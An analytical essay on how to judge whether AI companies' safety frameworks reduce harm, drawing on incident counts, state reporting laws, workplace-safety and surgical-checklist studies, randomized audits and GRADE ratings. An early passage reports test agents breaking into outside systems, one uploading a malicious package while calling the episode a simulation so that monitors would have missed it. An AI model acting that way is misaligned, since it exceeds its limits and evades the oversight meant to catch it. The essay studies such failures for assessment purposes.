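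Companies that search harder for incidents can look worse than those that search less. For example, if a company had 10 incidents and found 80% of them, it would report 8, while a company that had 30 and found 10% would report only 3. When a company reports no incidents and we don't know whether it looked, the lack of reports isn't evidence that its models stayed within bounds.

Detection can also fail on the worst cases. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught the three incidents it studied most closely. The monitors would have missed the one that worried the company most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model repeatedly said it was in a simulation, and the monitors would also have treated the episode as one. An assessor therefore can't assume that the incidents a company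 finds are typical of those it misses.

The total also depends on what an assessor counts. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, because four runs attacked the same company. Those figures exclude an incident at the UK AI Security Institute that involved nine runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes that incident because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. An assessor could fairly report four incidents, five incidents, or 16 runs.

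The choice of denominator matters even more. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to security, and found no more cases of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million is one in 120 million. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model was told to attack something and had a working internet connection, but Anthropic has not published that number.

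The incidents weren't independent. The testing firm Irregular was involved in all eight cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Willison (2026) passes on a report that the firm was also involved in OpenAI's incident. Suppose Irregular fixes its setup and the three companies have no such incidents next year. The fall from eight to zero would look statistically significant (p ≈ 0.008), even if none of them had improved its framework.

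### What the break-ins say about the frameworks

All four companies had published frameworks by the time of these break-ins. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do, so Anthropic had deliberately run its models without their cyber safeguards. The incidents therefore can't show whether the safeguards on released models work. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

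The break-ins count against the companies' arrangements for testing dangerous models safely. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards, which suggests that its earlier rules were too weak. A framework that requires excellent tests can still create a hazard if nobody secures the test environment.

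These cases are indirect evidence about mass-casualty attacks, because the models exceeded their limits without an attacker's help. But they show how long a failure can go unnoticed. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, and its biological and chemical classifiers had an eleven-month gap. Two failures are a small sample, but they should lower an assessor's confidence that the company would quickly notice a third.

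### Incident databases and reporting duties

Public databases try to collect such cases, but their totals can mislead. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that has at least two entries for Meta's break-in. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies the same event as harm to property and disruption of operations. AI wrote both summaries. Someone adding up entries would count this event more than once, and would have to choose which entry to believe before counting it as harmful.

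Official databases need cleaning too. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal reports of crashes involving highly automated vehicles, which covered 977 incidents once duplicates were removed. They then excluded incidents for reasons such as not being a crash, happening off public roads or involving a human driving. Of the 736 that remained, only 159 were serious enough that a person might have called the police. In June 2025 the regulator raised the damage threshold for reporting, so the number of reports could fall without any car becoming safer.

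The new AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, a company has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. New York will allow 72 hours.

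These deadlines help only after someone has found the problem. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so Anthropic's January break-in could have gone unreported for seven months without violating the rule.

It might not have been reportable at all. The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident under California's law:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
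- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-ins, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they did. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover OpenAI's case either, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. A law that leaves out most near misses will produce too few reports to show a trend.

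The public has learned little from California's reports so far. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records laws. The state will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in January 2027. Anonymity may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from linking an incident to a particular framework.

Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Waymo volunteers its mileage but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate how often the competitors' cars crash. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily, and official guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect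 is.

AI companies could supply most of the missing denominators for incident rates. They know how many conversations touch on dangerous biology, how many agents run with internet access, and how many tests run with safeguards off. They don't know how many people are trying to plan an attack, since careful attackers hide their purpose and some use other companies' models. A regulator could still ask companies for the monthly numbers they have, a description of how they searched for incidents, and one shared identifier for each event.

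California has a chance to add such requirements. After the break-ins, its governor ordered agencies to develop new safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

### Whether near misses predict disasters

Counting near misses would be most useful if their number rose and fell with the number of disasters. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, argued in 1931 that for every major workplace injury there were about 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

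In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe from explosions and leaks. But falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so reducing them doesn't make an explosion less likely.

Waymo's data make it possible to test the idea of a fixed ratio. In the human benchmark there are about 18 injury crashes for every crash that seriously injures or kills someone. At that ratio, Waymo's 182 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were only three. If the expected number were really ten, three or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time. (Waymo leaves out cases for which it couldn't get the police report in time, so the true number could be slightly higher.)

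The mix of crash types had also changed. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes in the human benchmark, but nearly half of Waymo's. Waymo's cars avoid almost all injury crashes at intersections but only about half of the rear-end ones, so there was no reason to expect the old ratio to hold. In this case, counting less serious crashes understated the improvement, but with a different technology it could overstate it.

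The same could happen with AI misuse. If a company's filters stop careless amateurs but not trained biologists, the number of incidents could fall by 90% while the risk of a mass-casualty attack barely changes.

Near misses can still help people find out what went wrong. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and other aviation workers since 1976, and it cautions that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. But a single report can reveal a confusing procedure before it causes a crash. Similarly, a single break-in prompted Anthropic to search its records and find the faulty test setup.

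To learn about mass-casualty attacks, an assessor should look for near misses that share most of the steps of such an attack. For example, a user who seems to be planning a biological attack might get past the filters before the AI company closes the account. The company should record how far the user got, what stopped the user, and how long it took to notice. A test in which an AI agent breaks into another company is a weaker example because it involves few of the same steps.

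## Comparing with what would have happened without the framework

Even a complete list of incidents and near misses can't show how many would have happened without a framework. Researchers have to estimate that number from observable cases, such as the same company at an earlier date or other companies at the same time.

### What each design assumes

Suppose a company has 20 serious safeguard failures in the year before it adopts a framework and 12 in the year after. If better monitoring software came on the market in that second year and every company bought it, the software would be a confounder, another cause that could explain the drop. A before-and-after study would still attribute the whole drop of eight to the framework.

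A comparison group helps with confounders of this kind. Suppose similar companies without a framework went from 18 failures to 15 over the same period. Comparing the two groups only in the second year gives a difference of three, which ignores the fact that they started at different levels. A difference-in-differences study subtracts one group's change from the other's:

effect = (20 − 12) − (18 − 15) = 5 failures prevented

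This comparison is accurate if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the framework. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before the framework took effect.

Companies that choose to adopt a framework may already be improving faster than others, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Assigning the framework by lottery solves this problem because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If every company will eventually get the framework, researchers can instead run a stepped-wedge trial, in which they draw lots for the order and compare companies that have the framework with those still waiting.

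| Design | What stands in for the missing outcome | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | The same organizations earlier | Nothing else changed the outcome |
| Comparison group | Similar organizations without the measure | The groups would otherwise have had the same outcomes |
| Difference-in-differences | The earlier level, adjusted for the comparison group's change | The groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
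| Staggered introduction | Organizations still waiting for the measure | The order has nothing to do with how outcomes were already changing |
| Randomization | Organizations that the lottery left out | People kept to the lottery, and enough organizations took part to balance the groups |

Every design with a comparison group also assumes that the framework doesn't affect the organizations without it. If rivals copy the filters that one company's framework requires, they improve too, and the estimate of the framework's effect will be too small.

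### One checklist, several answers

Researchers have used several of these designs to test one short safety document, the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before the hospitals introduced the checklist, and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world soon adopted the checklist.

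Ontario's government began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with about 106,000 after it. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%.

The 95% interval for the change in deaths runs from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have had a useful effect or none. If it caused the whole difference of 0.06 percentage points, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months. The interval rules out anything like the halving in the first study. But Ontario is a rich province, and in the first study's four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also have been chance (p = 0.18).

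Confounding could have exaggerated the first result. The researchers told each hospital where its safety practices were deficient, helped to train the staff and visited every site. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study. At one hospital, 94% of patients already received all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked, and that figure didn't change. Yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, which the researchers couldn't measure, might explain the fall, but so might the extra attention.

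Another hospital's figures make a real effect easier to believe. The share of its patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

Poor implementation could explain Ontario's small change. Hospitals there reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but a nurse can tick every box without the team having the conversation the checklist calls for. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports on an editorial published with the Ontario study by Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health.

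Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations, and where the odds of death fell only for those patients. But in a rushed emergency, the patient is more likely to die and staff are more likely to leave the checklist unfinished, so deaths and unfinished checklists would go together even if the checklist did nothing.

A third possibility is that Ontario's hospitals had little room to improve, because about 61% of the patients were day cases, who seldom die. But Urbach and colleagues also looked at emergency operations, where there was plenty of room for improvement. Deaths in that group fell from 4.51% of patients before the checklist to 4.12% afterwards, a drop of only about 9%, the same proportion as for all patients.

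Selective publication may have widened the gap between the Ontario result and earlier ones. Six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist, and three had significantly more. If each hospital had done its own study and only the six successes had been published, the checklist would have looked very effective.

A stepped-wedge trial avoids some of these problems. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues drew lots for the order in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals would start using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been chance.

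The 11.5% covers only operations where the team completed the whole checklist, so it has the same weakness as the Dutch figures. When Haugen and colleagues counted every operation after the switch, the complication rate fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4. This intention-to-treat analysis is fairer because it keeps the groups that the lottery created.

Five specialties are also too few for a lottery to reliably create similar groups. All three at the larger hospital started using the checklist before either of the two at the smaller one, so 64% of the patients treated without the checklist were at the larger hospital, compared with 77% of those treated with it. The effect on complications remained after the team adjusted for specialty, urgency and the patients' health. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, also describes a trial of 700 patients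 in India with nearly the opposite result, in which deaths fell but the overall complication rate did not.

The checklist probably reduces complications where hospitals train their teams and the teams complete it. Ontario's requirement, under which hospitals reported their own compliance, achieved much less and perhaps nothing. A law that requires AI companies to publish a framework and relies on them to report whether they follow it is more like Ontario's requirement than the Norwegian trial.

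### Inspections by lottery

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because somebody has been hurt there, so inspected workplaces can have more injuries than others even if inspections prevent injuries. AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons can be highly inaccurate for this reason.

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 others. Injuries fell by about 9% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%.

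The lottery contributed less to this result than the study's title suggests. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, explains that the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its names, so they had to choose similar workplaces themselves and use difference-in-differences. The department rated the evidence as moderate, partly because the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

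The same researchers later studied a much larger lottery run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces drawn for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries than those not drawn, over the year of the draw and the next three (p = 0.07).

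The effect of an actual inspection was probably larger than 3%. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces drawn in the lottery, and it inspected 24% of the others within three years. The lottery therefore raised the share inspected by about 56 percentage points, which implies an inspection effect of roughly 5% (3% / 0.56). This is approximate, because inspections of the workplaces not drawn mostly came later.

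The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reported that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The longer period and a different adjustment for who was inspected may explain some of the gap between the 9% and the 3%. An assessor should still give more weight to the 3%, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance. Inspections probably reduce injuries, but the benefit may be about half of what the California study suggested.

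Johnson and colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. AI regulators will have few auditors, so they would benefit from knowing where an audit would help most.

### Safety plans that companies write themselves

OSHA's inspectors enforce government rules, whereas a framework is a company's own plan. Since 1991, California has required employers to have a workplace safety plan. Employers must tell workers about risks, look for hazards and fix them, train staff, investigate injuries, and put all this in a written document, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

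Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012) reports that RAND researchers found fewer injuries only at businesses that inspectors had cited for neglecting the rule's more specific requirements. John Mendeloff, who led the study, called the effects "real, but not very large". Injuries fell by 20% after such a citation, or about one fewer a year at a workplace with 100 employees, according to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA's I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*. RAND found no evidence that the statewide rate of workplace deaths fell after the rule began.

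Luck may explain some of the 20%. If inspectors tend to arrive after an unusually bad year, the next year will usually be better whatever they do. But then businesses that inspectors visited without issuing those citations should have improved too, and RAND found a reduction only where inspectors had issued them. Most likely, writing a plan did little until somebody checked whether the business was carrying it out.

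The chemical industry's Responsible Care program resembles voluntary AI frameworks even more closely. The industry's American trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

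King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of plants of similar size making similar products. Members of the program reduced their emissions no faster than other companies, and in some analyses more slowly.

A before-and-after study would have made the program look like a great success, because the whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Simply comparing members with non-members in a single year would have made it look harmful, because dirtier companies were more likely to join.

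Comparing Responsible Care's members with non-members may understate the program's benefit. Non-members started improving faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the program might have caused this by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Safety frameworks could have the same effect on AI companies that don't publish one.

Later researchers used instrumental variables to try to account for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They looked for a factor that made a company more likely to join but affected the outcome only through membership, then used only the differences in membership explained by that factor. With this method, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that the program raised members' toxic pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing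 the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it cut accidents by 69%.

The accident estimate uses pressure from pollution regulators as an instrument for membership, which assumes that this pressure affects accidents only by making companies join. That is doubtful, because a company under pressure might also run its plants more carefully. When the same researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 2.99 using the instrument.

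Still, Responsible Care may have reduced accidents while doing nothing for routine pollution. Accidents are more like an AI catastrophe than routine pollution is, so the emissions data don't clearly show that the program failed.

The program made outside certification mandatory in 2005, which offers some evidence about adding audits to a voluntary code. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the reforms that followed his study seem to have had a positive effect. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect of certification on emissions, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Although these studies could have missed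 a modest benefit, they are a reason not to assume that Illinois's audits will reduce harm just because the auditors are independent.

### The start dates of the new laws

The state AI laws take effect in January 2026 in California and in January 2027 in New York and Illinois. A researcher might hope to use these different dates as a natural experiment, in which a change in the rules divides organizations into groups almost at random.

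Comparing states with and without a law can work for factories, because a factory in California has to follow California's rules and one in Texas doesn't. An AI company usually offers the same model everywhere. If it adds a filter because of New York's law, the filter also covers users in Texas, so comparing the two states would show no effect even if the law worked.

Comparing companies is no easier. The laws apply mostly to the same few large developers, so the duties that begin in January 2027 will fall mostly on companies that California already regulates. Smaller developers could serve as a comparison group, but they tend to have weaker models, and the danger from those models would have changed at a different rate even without the laws. Comparing companies just above New York's $500 million revenue threshold with companies just below it would be fairer, but would require dozens of companies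 near the threshold.

Even a perfect split between covered and uncovered companies would provide little evidence. Suppose a lottery chose which four of eight similar companies a law would cover. There are 70 ways to make that choice. If all four covered companies did better than all four others, the result would be statistically significant (p = 2/70, or about 0.03). If one uncovered company did better than just one covered company, the result would not be significant (p = 4/70, or about 0.06).

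Companies also act before a law takes effect. The Future of Life Institute noted that five of them published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Suppose a company prepares for New York's law by halving its safeguard failures in the autumn of 2026. A comparison of December with February would then show no change, even though the law had caused an improvement. A researcher could instead measure from the day the governor signed the law, but companies may begin to prepare while legislators are still debating it.

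Other events would confuse the comparison further. The European Commission's new power to fine developers and the break-ins of 2026 could each lead to better safeguards in 2027. The New York and Illinois laws also start on the same date, so nobody could separate their effects.

The dates are more useful for studying an outcome that a single provision should change immediately. For example, New York's deadline for reporting serious incidents is much shorter than California's. If the median reporting delay fell from ten days to two in January 2027, the new deadline would be the obvious explanation. Regulators could calculate the delay from reports they already hold. The drop would show that the law had made companies report faster, but not that it had prevented an attack.

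### What a company or regulator could randomize

Since there are so few companies, researchers should randomize things that each company has many of.

Audits are a good candidate for a randomized trial. A large developer has many safeguards that can fail without anyone noticing, such as classifiers, limits on who can copy the model's weights, and barriers between test machines and the internet. Auditors could list these safeguards, inspect a random half without warning, and check all of them six months later. Suppose eight companies have 25 safeguards each, so auditors inspect 100 and leave 100 alone. If 8% of the inspected safeguards and 20% of the uninspected ones have lapsed by the final check, a trial of this size would have about a 70% chance of detecting the difference.

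The result would probably understate the benefit of audits, because staff who expect an inspector may check everything. But it would count the right kind of failure, such as Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its biological and chemical classifiers, which a surprise inspection might have found.

Companies could also vary safeguard settings across users. A company with a stricter filter ready could keep the existing filter for everyone and add the new one for a random half of customers. Reviewers who don't know which group a conversation came from would count the dangerous answers that got through and the harmless requests that the filters blocked. The company should assign settings by customer, not by account, since someone who is blocked on one account may open another. It still wouldn't learn whether blocked customers had gone to a rival's model.

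Internal reviews suit a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group receives the intervention but the order is random. A company that plans to review how 20 of its teams use AI agents can't review them all at once. If it randomizes the order, the teams still waiting form a comparison group, and the company can use its logs to count how often each team's agents went beyond their permissions. Evaluators already working inside the company could randomize the order and publish the analysis plan before the trial starts.

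These trials would measure the effect of particular safeguards and reviews. Researchers would need a different experiment to find out whether a framework changes a company's decisions. They could give experienced safety staff the test results of past models, with the models' names removed, and ask whether to release each one. A randomly chosen half of the staff would also receive the framework's thresholds and required safeguards. If that half approved fewer dangerous models, the framework would have changed their judgement. The participants would have to come from other organizations, because the company's own staff already know its framework. They would also have no revenue at stake, so the framework might influence them more than the executives who make the real decision.

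### The objection to withholding a safeguard

Many people will object that if a safeguard might save lives, it is wrong to withhold it from anyone for the sake of an experiment. The objection is stronger for AI experiments than for many medical trials, because the people who could be harmed are members of the public who never agreed to take part.

The simplest defense of assigning audits at random is that there aren't enough to go around. OSHA used a lottery because it couldn't inspect every dangerous workplace, so some would have gone without an inspection anyway. AI auditors can't examine every safeguard in depth either, and choosing among them by lottery doesn't reduce the number that get audited.

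When there is enough of a safeguard for everyone, a stepped-wedge trial only delays it for some. Haugen and colleagues chose this design partly because they expected the checklist to do more good than harm and thought withholding it would be unethical. If the safeguard works, those who get it later are still less protected while they wait. But companies often introduce changes gradually for practical reasons, and choosing the order at random then adds no further delay.

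People can also be wrong about what works, as doctors were about the heart drugs in the CAST trial. A new filter could likewise do harm, for example if it blocked so many legitimate biologists that they moved to a model with no protection.

Companies change safeguards for all their users at once, without a comparison group. If the new safeguards on Fable 5.2 had been weaker than Anthropic believed, every user would have received them. Testing them on a random half of users first would have exposed fewer people to the mistake and made it easier to detect.

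None of these replies justifies switching off an established biological filter for a random half of the public. A single successful attack could kill thousands of people, and researchers would learn very little from the trial, since they would expect to count no attacks in either group. They should test that kind of safeguard in a closed laboratory, with harmless tasks that require similar skills.

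Somebody also has to decide which experiments are acceptable. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* notes that the ethics committee for the Norwegian checklist trial classed it as service improvement, so the researchers needed neither ethics approval nor patients' consent. An AI company could avoid scrutiny in the same way by calling an experiment product testing. A sensible rule would let companies test extra protections on randomly chosen users without outside approval, but require approval for any experiment that gives some users weaker safeguards than they have now.

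## Rating the whole body of evidence with GRADE

Until companies run experiments like these, an assessor has to combine audits, safeguard tests, incident counts and studies from other industries. Medicine has a standard way of rating such a mixture, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). AGREE II scores how carefully people wrote a guideline, whereas GRADE rates how much confidence the evidence behind it deserves. Researchers began developing it in 2000, and more than 120 organizations now endorse or use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*

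### How a rating works

An assessor begins with a question that names the people, the measure, the alternative and the outcomes. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether people who wear compression stockings on long flights get fewer blood clots and less swelling than people who don't.

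The assessor lists the outcomes that matter and rates their importance from 1 to 9 before looking at the studies. An outcome rated 7 or higher is critical to the decision. GRADE's handbook warns against listing only what researchers happened to measure. If nobody has studied an important outcome, the assessor leaves its row in the table empty so that readers can see the gap.

Each outcome then gets its own rating for certainty.

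| Certainty | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different |

The same studies can give different levels of certainty for different outcomes. Stockings reduced symptomless clots from about 10 per 1,000 low-risk travelers to 1 per 1,000, and the certainty was high. They also reduced swelling, but the certainty was low, because the researchers used an unvalidated scale and the people scoring it knew who had worn stockings.

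Evidence from randomized trials starts at a rating of high, and evidence from other studies starts at low because their groups may have differed before the intervention. The assessor then considers five reasons to lower the rating.

| Reason | The problem | Levels lost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The studies have flaws, such as losing track of many participants | 1 or 2 |
| Inconsistency | The studies disagree and nobody can explain why | 1 or 2 |
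| Indirectness | The studies covered different people, measures or outcomes | 1 or 2 |
| Imprecision | There are too few data to tell a useful effect from none | 1 or 2 |
| Publication bias | Disappointing results probably stayed unpublished | 1 |

Publication bias can be severe. The handbook describes 74 antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to the American drug regulator. Of the 38 trials the regulator viewed as positive, 37 were published, compared with only 14 of the 36 negative ones.

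Three things can raise a rating, mostly for studies without randomization. The first is a large effect, where at least doubling or halving a risk can add one level and a fivefold change can add two. The second is a dose-response pattern, in which more of the measure produces more of the effect. The third is an effect that appeared even though every plausible confounder would have hidden it. An assessor should rarely raise a rating if the evidence has serious flaws.

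The starting level changes if the assessor uses ROBINS-I, a questionnaire about bias in studies without randomization. All evidence then starts at high, because the questionnaire already covers the lack of randomization. But Schünemann and colleagues explain that such studies should generally lose two levels for not being randomized, with very few exceptions. Because they can lose two or even three levels, most end up at low or below, as they would without ROBINS-I. Reviewers use this version of GRADE for policies as well as treatments, as in *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*, a review of a Chinese health insurance reform.

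GRADE treats expert opinion as an interpretation of evidence, so it has no starting level of its own, and the assessor has to identify the evidence behind it. If a doctor recommends a drug because it seemed to help her own patients, the evidence is a series of cases without a comparison group, which usually rates very low. If she relies on a large trial, the assessor should rate the trial. Experts still choose the outcomes, judge how well a study fits the question, and weigh benefits against downsides.

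### Rating the claim about mass-casualty attacks

An assessor can now rate the claim that a company's framework makes its models less likely to help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. The intervention is the framework as the company actually follows it, the comparison is the same company building the same models without a framework, and the critical outcome is an attack that a model helped to cause.

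GRADE also requires the assessor to list undesirable outcomes. A framework could give regulators a false sense of security, or its filters could lead legitimate biologists to switch to an unprotected model. Both outcomes belong in the table even if there is no evidence to enter for them.

Several of an assessor's sources don't belong in the body of evidence for an effect. SaferAI's percentages describe the framework's text, and audits describe how well the company follows it. Both help define the measure, but neither compares harm with and without it. The AI Safety Index and the Delphi panels are expert opinion, so the assessor should look for the studies the experts relied on.

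That leaves five bodies of evidence. The numbers in the table are levels lost, and they are judgements that another assessor could dispute.

| Evidence | Start | Bias | Inconsistency | Indirectness | Imprecision | Publication bias | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of mass-casualty attacks | Low | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Very low |
| Laboratory trial of novices with and without models | High | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Very low |
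| Tests of how well filters hold | Low | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Very low |
| Chemical industry's voluntary code and accidents | Low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Very low |
| Workplace inspections chosen by lottery | High | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Very low |

**Risk of bias.** The record of attacks has no comparison group, and investigators might not discover that a model had helped an attacker. Chemical companies chose whether to join the voluntary code, so members may have differed from other companies in ways that affected accidents. Tests of filters lose one level of certainty because the people running them usually know which model they are testing, and how hard they try affects the result. The two randomized studies lose no levels for risk of bias.

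**Inconsistency.** Researchers' estimates of how many accidents the chemical code prevented differ more than fourfold, depending on the method. Their finding that pollution rose concerns a different outcome, so it would need its own rating. Most of the other rows rely on one main study or comparison, so a lack of inconsistency may only mean that there was no second result to compare.

**Indirectness** is the most damaging problem for four of the five rows. The laboratory trial measured whether models from mid-2025 helped novices, but didn't test any framework. Filter tests are more direct, but blocking a request doesn't necessarily prevent an attack, and the company might have installed the filter without a framework. The chemical code and the inspections concern accidents in other industries, where nobody was trying to defeat the safety measures. The record of attacks covers the right outcome,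 but most of it comes from older and weaker models.

**Imprecision.** The laboratory trial had too few successes to show whether models helped or hindered novices. The inspection study's main result could have been due to chance. A record with few or no attacks is even less informative.

**Publication bias.** Companies decide which safeguard tests to publish, and a company whose filter failed has little reason to publish that result. The laboratory trial's team registered its main outcome in advance and published a null result, so that row is not marked down for publication bias.

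None of GRADE's reasons for raising a rating applies. The UK AI Security Institute's experts took roughly 42 times as long to get past a later model's biological safeguards as an earlier one's. That ratio is far above GRADE's threshold for a very large effect, but it measures experts' time, and nobody knows how much the extra time changes the number of attacks. No study shows that stricter frameworks go with less harm. Reviewers can raise a rating because of confounders only if all the plausible ones bias the result in the same direction, and here they don't. Companies with frameworks tend to build the most capable models, which would make their frameworks look worse than they are, but they also have more money and staff, which would have the opposite effect.

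A more generous assessor would reach nearly the same result. If she thought factory inspections were fairly similar to AI frameworks, the inspection row would lose one level for indirectness instead of two and end at low certainty. The laboratory trial would stay at very low even if she rated its imprecision as serious rather than very serious.

A "very low" rating means that any estimate of frameworks' effect is likely to be far from the true effect, not that frameworks probably fail. No study has compared attacks with and without a framework, so there is no estimate to rate. Schünemann and colleagues mark such an effect as "not estimable". For example, none of the 2,821 travelers in the stocking studies had a blood clot in the lungs, so nobody could calculate how much stockings reduced that risk.

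They add that the certainty might still be high if researchers checked properly for the event and it didn't happen in so many people. By the rule of three, the risk would then be below about 1 in 940. By the same rule, twelve AI companies going a year without a catastrophe would show only that the rate was below about one per four company-years, which is not reassuring.

### A machine-learning review that tried the same thing

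GRADE is rare in AI research, but Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*. They reviewed 2,289 studies of AI systems that choose which model, part of a model or agent should handle a task, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every comparison between methods.

The reasons will be familiar to readers of company safety reports. Researchers chose the baselines they compared their own methods with. Three-quarters of the empirical studies didn't report repeated runs or how much the results varied, and 38% of the comparisons had a high risk of bias. Methods with better results seemed to tend to save less computing power, with a correlation of −0.54 across all studies, but the correlation was only −0.13 among studies in named journals and conferences.

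Mai and colleagues had 1,163 studies for their best-supported comparison, with outcomes that anyone can measure on a computer, and still rated the evidence as only low certainty. Machine-learning researchers could fix many of the problems with that evidence by rerunning experiments with fairer baselines, but an assessor of frameworks can't create more companies or observe more attacks.

The review also shows how much the starting level matters. Performance comparisons start at low in its text but at high in its table of ratings. The best-supported comparison has two main concerns, bias and indirectness. Losing a level for each takes it from high to low, the published rating. If it had started at low, it would have ended at very low, like the other comparisons.

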